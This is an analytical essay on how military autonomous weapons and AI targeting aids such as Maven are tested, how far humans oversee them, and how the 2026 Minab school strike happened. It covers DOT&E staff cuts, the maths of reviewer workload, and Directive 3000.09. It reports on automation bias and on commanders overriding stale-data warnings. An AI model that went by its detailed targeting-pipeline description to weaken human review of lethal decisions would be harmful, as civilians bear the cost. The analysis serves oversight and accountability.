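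The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically with little or no human involvement. Several of its methods would also suit weapons with a person in the loop. In failure path testing, engineers follow what happens after something breaks. In system-theoretic process analysis, they map who controls what and what information comes back to them, then look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. This analysis should identify commands such as "Bring your launchers to ready", the order in the second Patriot shootdown.

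Another method, cognitive instrumentation, records what the software perceived and decided as well as what it did. Investigators could then see whether the computer had the correct information at the time.

However, the guidebook may cover only one of the modes of a weapon like Patriot. It excludes the automation of tasks on human-operated systems, and decision aids that do not physically act. Patriot's automatic mode seems to be covered, because the machine can choose and fire by itself. Its semi-automatic mode might not be, although it uses the same software and radar. A programme office could reasonably describe the same weapon as covered or not, and a crew can change the mode with a switch. It would be safer to test both modes, and the change between them, whatever the guidebook covers.

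It also acknowledges that the Pentagon's models and measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. It notes that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester. This is an unusual statement for a military organisation to publish, given how often accident boards have looked first at the operator.

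### Testing again after an update

Once a weapon is in service, its software keeps changing. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing has to involve users throughout a system's life, and that traditional human-factors methods need adapting for AI systems that require monitoring after deployment. Pentagon policy already requires some testing after deployment. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, a service's test agency must test capability upgrades after fielding, as well as alterations that materially change performance.

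Much depends on who decides what is material. Take the earlier battery with 1,000 tracks, where the software mislabelled 2% of 980 friendly tracks and operators caught 90% of the errors, leaving about 2 wrongful engagements. An update halves the software's error rate to 1%. It also moves the IFF warning to a second screen, and operators now catch only 40% of the errors. The result is

980 × 0.01 × 0.60 ≈ 6

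wrongful engagements, three times as many as before. Engineers looking at the software alone would report that the weapon had improved, and might consider the new screen layout a cosmetic change.

Testers could catch this fairly cheaply by having crews work through equivalent scenarios on the old and new versions, with half the crews starting on each so that practice does not favour either. They would need to repeat only the parts of the operational test where the update changes what a crew sees or how much time it has.

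The Army now tests IBCS every year. Each year it submits a new annex to the test plan for DOT&E's approval and runs a campaign to try new radars and launchers with the system. According to DOT&E, the campaign is also meant to speed up the release and certification of equipment so that the Army can field upgrades annually. In the 2023 campaign, testers connected one new radar to one command post for three days of simulation and four days of live flying without enemy interference. This was a sensible first check of the connection, but it reveals little about how a crew would perform with many aircraft in the sky.

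In 2023 the Army expected to start the larger follow-on test in the summer of 2024, but the plan in a later edition of DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* was to hold it during the 2025 campaign. It ended on 2 October 2025, when soldiers used IBCS against two manoeuvring cruise missiles, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*. One purpose was to check whether the Army had corrected the deficiencies from the initial operational test. The Army had received permission for full-rate production two and a half years before the follow-on test ended.

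### The cuts at DOT&E

In late May 2025, while the Army was preparing that test, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the reorganization to save $300 million a year.

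Reports of the size of the cut vary because they start from different staffing figures. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, so it lost about half its actual staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian positions, some evidently vacant, and on that basis the civilian cut was 76%. The civilian cuts can't account for most of the savings, because each of the 52 jobs removed would have to save nearly $6 million. The order also ended most contractor support, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) puts at 100 to 200 people, and cuts to other spending must have made up much of the rest.

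Nearly seven years passed between the first IBCS user test and approval for full-rate production, largely because the software froze. There is a serious argument for faster testing, since units that wait for a better system have to fight with the old one. Hegseth later said that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". But a smaller test office would not have fixed the IBCS software, and it might have made it easier to buy the system while it still froze.

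Senator Elizabeth Warren almost immediately appealed to Hegseth to reverse the decision, which she said would cost service members' lives (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In October she and Representative Donald Norcross, also a Democrat, called the weakening of the office "dangerous" and said it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

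GAO published its own findings on 30 June 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Staff responsible for individual weapons said they now had more programmes, often outside their fields, and pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise. Those gaps could matter for air defence, since Hawley blamed electromagnetic interference for the false track that led to the loss of the Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

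Military Times describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025, but the 30 civilian and 15 military posts in Hegseth's order also total 45, so the office may simply have reached its planned size.

Oversight is also limited for programmes that use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 of them in February 2026. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational testing. If they did, a weapon might reach its crews without a formal test with typical users.

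GAO concluded that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify such a weapon. A year is probably too short for a case to appear. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released a letter that also quoted GAO on the loss of senior civilians, who had given DOT&E more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Rank matters when a tester has to tell a general that a system is not ready, as DOT&E told the Army before the first IBCS user test.

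At the end of that month, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the public would no longer get the office's reports. The Pentagon also removed 25 years of annual reports from public view, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, a summary of an article in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. Officials argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from many reports and identify American weaknesses. Critics replied that some direct links to the reports still worked.

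The officials' concern is plausible, because a list of which radars lose tracks, and when, would help an enemy. But the Pentagon could withhold those details and still publish how many crews took part, how they had trained and whether they could use the equipment. DOT&E's public report on the 2016 IBCS test described the frozen workstations, the false tracks and the 40% of operators who complained about their training. In the 2023 report, the corresponding findings were already classified.

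## AI systems that propose targets for a person to approve

A Patriot or Aegis crew judges objects that a radar has just detected. An AI targeting aid has a much wider search, looking through satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence files for things a commander may want to attack. It ranks what it finds and proposes targets, which people approve or refuse. The crew of a distant ship may then fire a cruise missile at a target they had no part in choosing.

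Waiting usually does less harm here than in air defence. A missile crew that hesitates for a minute may let an attacker through, but a naval headquarters will probably still be there tomorrow, so a reviewer can refuse a doubtful target today and look at it again. Some targets move, and planners who want surprise on the first day of a war will object that tomorrow is too late. Even so, the reviewer is short of time mainly because the list has hundreds of other targets.

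The evidence also goes out of date. A radar track lasts for minutes, but a building can stay on a target list for ten years, during which the soldiers may move out and other people may move in. Reviewers learn less from their mistakes than air defence crews do. A crew that hits a friendly aircraft will normally hear about it soon afterwards, but someone who approves the wrong building may hear nothing for months and may approve others in the same way in the meantime.

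### From raw data to a proposed strike

The best-known tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that machine learning had helped identify the more than 85 targets that US forces had hit in Iraq and Syria in one night. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, this was the first public American statement about the use of Maven's algorithms in particular strikes.

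By 2026 Maven did much more. It gathered data from more than 150 inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that it combined radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Software then classified objects in the data and suggested targets in order of priority. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley said Maven next identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and proposed routes and munitions. A person then decided whether to approve the strike.

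According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a planner can do all this by clicking and dragging in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also includes Anthropic's language model, Claude, but accounts differ on what it does. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes a model that ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A ranking is harder to check than a summary, because the reviewer would have to know why one target came above another rather than just compare the text with the original document.

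Maven shows the reviewer the map, the proposed targets and the suggested ways of attacking them in one place. To catch a mistake, the reviewer also needs to know how old the evidence for each target is, and whether sources that agree all drew on the same original source. It is unclear from public descriptions whether Maven shows this.

It is also unclear what training a reviewer must have. A US Army photograph shows a major training on Maven on 20 February 2026, eight days before the war with Iran began, but not what the course covers or whether anyone fails it. Training and certification also may not prevent errors, since Patriot crews had both in 2003 and still shot down friendly aircraft.

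Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, told him that AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets. The fixed targets that pass through Maven, such as a naval base, usually come from lists that people have compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at these targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. On this account, computer vision software compares old and new satellite images only if a reviewer notices something odd and asks for the comparison.

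### The accuracy of the pair

Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may well have improved since then, and these percentages do not distinguish objects Maven missed from those it misidentified.

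A commander also needs to know how accurate an analyst is when using Maven, which can't be calculated from Maven's accuracy alone (60%) and the analyst's alone (84%). Suppose both examine the same pictures, and the analyst accepts Maven's answer half the time with no sense of when it is right. Accuracy falls to (60 + 84) / 2 = 72%, worse than the analyst working alone. Now suppose the two make mistakes independently and the analyst always knows which answer to trust. The pair then fails only when both are wrong, in 0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4% of cases, so it is right almost 94% of the time. No real analyst could do that well, but the same analyst and software can do much better or much worse together depending on how well the analyst distinguishes Maven's good answers from its bad ones.

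Experiments suggest that people are often poor at judging an AI system's proposals. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people and AI working on the same task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in tasks that required a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Approving a target is a decision, while drafting a plan of attack is closer to creation, so Maven might improve its users' plans and weaken their judgement of the target in the same session.

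Vaccaro's team also found that combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better. By the published figures, Maven's users are in the first group. If a future Maven reached 95% and analysts using it reached 90%, the combination would count as a loss by Vaccaro's measure because it did worse than the AI alone, but it would still beat the 84% that analysts achieve without Maven. Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore does not quite follow. Vaccaro's finding is a better reason to ask what the person adds than to keep the software weak.

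These averages may not apply to people who approve air strikes professionally. The West Point cadets in the experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin resemble them more than members of the public would, but cadets have not spent years studying satellite pictures. Experience could help a reviewer spot a mistake, but it could also teach the reviewer that the list is nearly always right and so make the rare error easier to miss.

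### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. Later accounts, which draw on a Bloomberg investigation, put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

Strong evidence indicates that the missile was American. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval facility next door on the same date, and fragments that munitions experts judged consistent with a Tomahawk. Only the United States was known to be using Tomahawks in the war. The military's own first reviews indicated within a week that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review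 of intelligence tied to strike*, which relied on three unnamed sources. Just Security counted three impacts on the compound, while officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks had hit the school.

The government has not confirmed any of this. In early July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings. President Trump said that old intelligence might have led to the attack, but he doubted that anyone could write a conclusive report. By October, officials had told journalists that the report was nearly complete and that the Pentagon planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had draft laws that would force its release. Almost everything known about the cause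 therefore comes from satellite pictures that anyone can check and anonymous officials whose claims the public cannot verify.

### An old record

The pictures show that the school was once inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website. Defense Secretary Hegseth alleged at a briefing in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. But Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that the military's preliminary finding was that US forces struck the school by accident while attacking the base beside it, probably because Central Command used old information to work out the coordinates.

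An intelligence analyst apparently noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

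According to The Free Press Journal, The New York Times found that targeting staff relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This fits poorly with the other reported details, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. Either the image was older than that, or it showed the changes and nobody recognised what they meant. Newer pictures would solve only the first problem.

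The most serious allegation, reported by Cohen, is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that information about possible targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Harici, a Turkish outlet that summarised CNN's reporting, adds that the warnings were automatic and that only a senior officer's approval could put a target on the strike list.

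It would help to know how many other targets carried the same warning. If only a few did, ignoring it was reckless. If the list was decades old and half its entries had the warning, officers had probably learned to dismiss it, as sailors on the Gettysburg grew used to resetting their IFF. Overriding it would still have been a mistake, but the alert's design would have contributed to it.

A satellite had photographed the playground and an analyst had noticed the change, but this information never reached the record that planners used. The earlier accidents were judged by where the correct information was, and by that rule the sensors and recognition software were not the main problem here. This is an interface failure only if "interface" includes the links between databases as well as the reviewer's screen.

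### What is known about the part AI played

Central Command used Maven in the campaign, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has spoken publicly about using advanced AI tools. But nobody has shown that Maven or Claude proposed the Minab school as a target. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* distinguishes between using AI in the campaign and AI choosing this target, and notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

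In March, the sources who spoke to Albergotti blamed people. They thought the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that humans had built over many years, so no software needed to discover it. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining Central Command and the agencies that supply intelligence and satellite imagery. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates someone gave it. He had no inside knowledge, but his guess is consistent with CNN's account. If this version of events is right, the low accuracy figures for Maven's object recognition are irrelevant, because the strike did not depend on the software recognising an object such as a tank under a net.

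Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI in an investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order to make the first assault overwhelming, which left less time to check targets.

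The two accounts are compatible. People created the faulty record, and other people then assumed that software would catch the fault. This would be automation bias in the form of an error of omission. The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the system would flag such a problem, and Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true, and a reviewer could still have misunderstood what an unflagged target meant.

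This is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings did appear and commanders ignored them. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the database where officers approve targets, but not in Maven, where staff later planned strikes on the approved targets. A senior officer could then have overridden a warning in the database, and a planner who saw none in Maven could have assumed there was none. This is speculation, but the Pentagon could confirm or refute it by publishing what each person's screen showed. On the Vincennes, Aegis recorded enough data for investigators to check the crew's memories against it. A similar record from Maven, if one exists, would do more than further interviews to settle the argument about AI.

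After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source quoted by Bloomberg. The tools should help, but staff will also have a much better reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound. The military therefore needs to know how often the tools miss a problem before reviewers begin to depend on them.

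### The military and its critics

Admiral Cooper says that AI sorts the data and people decide. In a video that DefenseScoop reported on in March, he said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," and credited AI tools with cutting to seconds work that had taken hours or days. *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, in The Morung Express, reports that he later told a Pentagon briefing that people are always in the loop.

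On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reported the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who presses it often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement before a strike.

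Cooper's statement about who makes the decision is compatible with the critics' question about what that person knows when making it. Every reported fact about Minab is consistent with a human having approved the target, and CNN's account can be true only if one did. So his assurance, even if true, doesn't show how many wrong targets a reviewer would catch. Wilson and colleagues criticize as "humanwashing" the practice of mentioning a person in the loop without evidence that the person makes any difference. They suggest asking how often reviewers overrule the machine. An army could answer them by showing that its reviewers refuse, say, 5% of proposals, mostly for good reasons.

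Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that policymakers should ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. He said that a small change in input can greatly change a statistical system's output, and that it is hard to reconstruct how a complex one reached a recommendation. He also called for special training for people who work on targeting.

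The five witnesses listed for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, came from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so nobody there could have given a first-hand account of Central Command's current procedures. Separately, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That legal judgement concerns an indiscriminate attack and does not depend on whether software or a person first put the school on the target list.

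### Forty-two targets an hour

Both sides of this argument cite the speed of the campaign. Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Other outlets report the number differently. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, writes that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day, while The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Somebody had to review every target that US forces struck, even though an AI did not necessarily propose them all and Albergotti's sources suggest that many came from older lists.

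A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. If reviewers share them equally, the average time for each is

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 / (targets per day × reviews per target),

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The table assumes that reviewers do nothing else and that they approve everything. The numbers of reviewers are assumptions. The last column uses a slower rate. Cooper said that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by 11 March, so after the first 1,000 they struck about 4,500 in ten days, or 450 a day.

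| Reviewers on duty at any time | 1,000 a day, one review each | 1,000 a day, two reviews each | 450 a day, one review each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours | 5.3 hours |

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 40 people working 12-hour shifts. Those on duty also eat, attend briefings and answer the telephone. If they spend three-quarters of their time on review, the average time per proposal falls from 29 minutes to about 22. If they also refuse one proposal in five, they must review 1,250 to approve 1,000, and the average falls to about 17 minutes.

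The calculation is also too pessimistic for fixed targets, because their review starts before the war. If the 20 reviewers spread the first day's list over the previous 48 hours, they have twice as long. The Minab site had been in the database for years, so the military had time to correct that record. But on the eve of the war, it may not have had time to find out which of its thousand records were wrong.

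The average also leaves out the choice a commander faces. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 targets are recent and need five minutes each, while 200 have old records and need two hours each. The total is 28,000 minutes, and 20 people on duty for a day have 28,800, which is just enough. If 400 have old records, the total rises to 51,000 minutes. The commander can then find 16 more reviewers, postpone about 185 of the targets with old records, or approve them without the full check. Postponing them would still have allowed more than 800 strikes on the first day. If Cohen's sources are right about expediency, officers at Central Command chose to skip the full check.

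Some checks take much less work. Albergotti writes that an internet search might have prevented the disaster, and that even Iranian business listings included the school. If a search takes ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. They would have to read Persian and match map coordinates to names, and many searches would turn up nothing useful. But a search uses information from outside the military's database, so it can expose an error that every program connected to that database repeats.

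### Testing the list and its reviewers

A public evaluation would have to check the accuracy of the target list first, because a reviewer who receives 1,000 sound targets will look excellent however carelessly they review them. Analysts with no connection to the original work could pick sites from the database at random and check them against current pictures and local sources. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten wrong sites in every 1,000, by the arithmetic for rare events in the previous section.

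The next step is to test the reviewers. Testers could give them a practice list of 100 targets, including ten buildings that have become schools or clinics since their files were last updated. Some reviewers would use Maven and others the older methods, some would have half an hour for each target and others three minutes, and only half would see the age of each source. The testers would count how many of the ten each group approved and how many of the 90 valid targets it refused. They should not tell the reviewers that the list contains errors. They would also need a fair number of reviewers, since ten wrong targets per person is a small sample.

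Such a test would also help distinguish between the possible explanations for Minab. If reviewers with Maven approve more of the wrong targets than reviewers without it, the officials cited by Bloomberg are probably right about over-reliance. If all reviewers do badly in three minutes and well in thirty, the pace of review matters more than the software. If they do badly under all conditions, the fault lies in the information in the file.

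An evaluation should also track what happens when someone in the organisation doubts a target. The 2019 analyst noticed the change, but a test that scored only the final reviewers would have missed this. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a July letter to the Pentagon with questions about what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. A tester could have an analyst file a concern about a practice target, then check whether the person who approves strikes sees it.

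The published accuracy figures measure Maven and the analysts separately, and the public accounts of Minab do not draw on any test of the two together. The Pentagon may have run such a test and classified it, and it has withdrawn its test office's annual reports from public view. Any such test would also need to be repeated regularly. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in a commentary carried by Homeland Security News Wire that a certificate means less once a weapon's software keeps learning after approval. A system that never learns has a similar problem if the places in its database keep changing.

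Finally, reviewers need to know what happened to the targets they approved. The military normally finds this out through a three-stage damage assessment. In the last stage, analysts study all the relevant intelligence about a strike. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews while strikes on Iran continued. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it needed more time because the failures went back years. That may justify delaying a finding of blame, but it does not explain why officers who were still approving targets could not learn what had gone wrong with this one.

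## The rules on who may operate a weapon with autonomous functions

The Pentagon has no rule that a human must always make the final decision on what to shoot with conventional weapons. When Admiral Cooper said that humans would always make that decision, many listeners probably assumed he was describing a legal requirement. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. It requires human judgement, realistic testing and training, but does not specify when the person must exercise that judgement.

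The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers two classes of weapon. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank them first. A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore autonomous, and one with a human in the loop is semi-autonomous. A weapon with both modes, such as Patriot, counts as autonomous.

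### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Weapons of both classes must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". The services must test each weapon under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and provide matching training, doctrine and procedures.

The rules on the interface are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily and tell which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. It must also give them "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In 2024, the screens on Gettysburg did not show that the IFF was failing, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on feedback.

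The directive's definition of a failure includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction, as well as software errors and jamming. If a crew fires at the wrong track because of a confusing screen, that counts as a failure of the weapon system, whereas the Army's Patriot assessors could record it as a training problem. Under the definition, reducing failures also does not mean never engaging targets, so a tester who follows it has to count missed attackers as well as wrongful engagements.

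The requirements for operators are less detailed. Each service must certify that its operators "have been trained" in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The directive sets no passing score, renewal date or independent evaluator. On paper, a service could comply by certifying that everyone had completed a course, whereas the Army's crew tables, despite their faults, require more.

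After the initial operational test, changes to a weapon must be tested to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. DOT&E, the test office that Hegseth cut by about half, helps decide how much testing is needed. The directive particularly emphasizes new "operating states". An update that only moves the IFF warning to another screen might not create a new operating state, but it could change how many errors the crew catches.

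### Who can refuse a weapon

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Any of the three can stop the weapon by withholding approval, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

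In the second review, the officials must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interface, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring proof of how the weapon and its operators perform together. It does not specify how many crews must demonstrate this or how many mistakes they may make.

Weapons exempt from these reviews include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit the second description when they intercept missiles automatically, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft.

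Defenders of the exemption usually argue that ordinary reviews already ensure that such weapons are safe. Patriot weakens that argument, because operational tests had shown that it misclassified tracks, and the Army sent it to Iraq without fully correcting the problem. But a further review by three senior officials might not have changed that decision, since they would have read the same test reports. Such a review helps only if the officials ask for evidence that the testers did not collect, or reject a weapon because of evidence that others were willing to overlook.

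It is less clear whether the directive covers a targeting aid like Maven. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that suggests or prioritises targets for an operator. Lawyers could treat Maven either as part of the weapon that fires or as a separate planning tool. If it is a separate tool, the directive's rules on interfaces and training do not apply to it.

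### Judgement without a loop

The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) that his colleagues left the phrase out on purpose. They wanted a human to make an informed decision before force is used, but not necessarily about each target. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

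Horowitz gives the example of Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can handle. Horowitz finds human judgement at two points, when a commander authorises the use of the gun and when the operator changes the mode. He also imagines a missile that uses AI to search for an enemy aircraft after launch and can't be recalled. On his reading, the commander and the person who launches it have both exercised judgement, as they do with existing radar-guided missiles.

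Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a separate policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using them.

Horowitz is convincing about what the directive requires. He also recommends dropping the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" because they suggest continuous supervision that many existing weapons do not have. He helped write the directive and thinks misreadings of it are slowing down useful weapons, so he has an interest in how it is read. His advice would suit commanders better than testers. Before designing a trial, a tester has to know whether a person is in or on the loop, because that determines what happens when the person is distracted.

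If operators exercise their judgement when they change the system's mode, rather than at launch, testers need to check whether crews know which mode the system is in and what will happen next. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, a human decision preceded the launch, but the officer who made it by giving the "ready" order did not realise he was doing so.

Officials still promise more than the directive requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The report also describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure. The revised doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI would initiate them and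 humans would monitor, putting people on the loop rather than in it. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines for such systems but does not supply them.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The clause mentions the rapid development of AI and respect for the chain of command, but contains no instructions about interfaces or testing with crews. Horowitz analysed the 2023 version of the directive, and a Senate bill introduced three days after the memorandum largely follows that version.

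Yearly reviews would be a considerable change, because Pentagon directives otherwise need review only every ten years. They would let officials respond to an accident while people still remember it. They could also disrupt programmes that take longer than a year to test, as nearly all do, because a programme might design its trials under one version of the directive and seek approval under another.

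*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum's separate provision on training requires the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to create a curriculum on what AI can do, its limitations and its uses. This general knowledge would help a reviewer understand why software misses things, but not what a missing warning means on a particular screen.

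### Britain, Article 36 and the United Nations

The British Ministry of Defence covers this subject in two internal rulebooks. JSP 912 deals with human factors in all equipment, including staffing, training and the design of controls. JSP 936, published in 2024, deals with making AI dependable. Together they treat the user as part of what the ministry is buying, but neither licenses a particular crew to operate a weapon. Any refusal under these rules has to come from within the ministry that wants the weapon, as it does in the Pentagon.

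Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state party that develops or acquires any new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding, both under the Pentagon's own rules.

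A legal review depends on test results, though it does not itself test or certify operators. A lawyer needs results from typical crews, as well as a figure for the software's accuracy, to decide whether soldiers can use a weapon in a way that distinguishes military targets from civilians.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for about a decade, in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reviews what these talks covered about operators. In 2018, delegates said that operators should know a weapon's characteristics, be sure it suits its surroundings, and have reliable information about both. In 2019, the group agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In 2021, the US delegation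 said that personnel should "be certified by relevant authorities". A 2023 report recommended training operators and limiting a weapon's targets, area and time of operation.

None of this is binding. States disagree even about the words. Many campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", while the US government prefers "appropriate human judgment". Deveraux describes control as involvement throughout an attack, and judgment as a looser idea that covers the critical parts of the attack. In 2024 Russia rejected "meaningful human control" as a term with no basis in law.

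| Rule | Does it test the equipment? | Does it certify the operator? | Who can refuse approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, under realistic conditions | The service certifies that operators have been trained | Any of three senior officials, for weapons that need their review |
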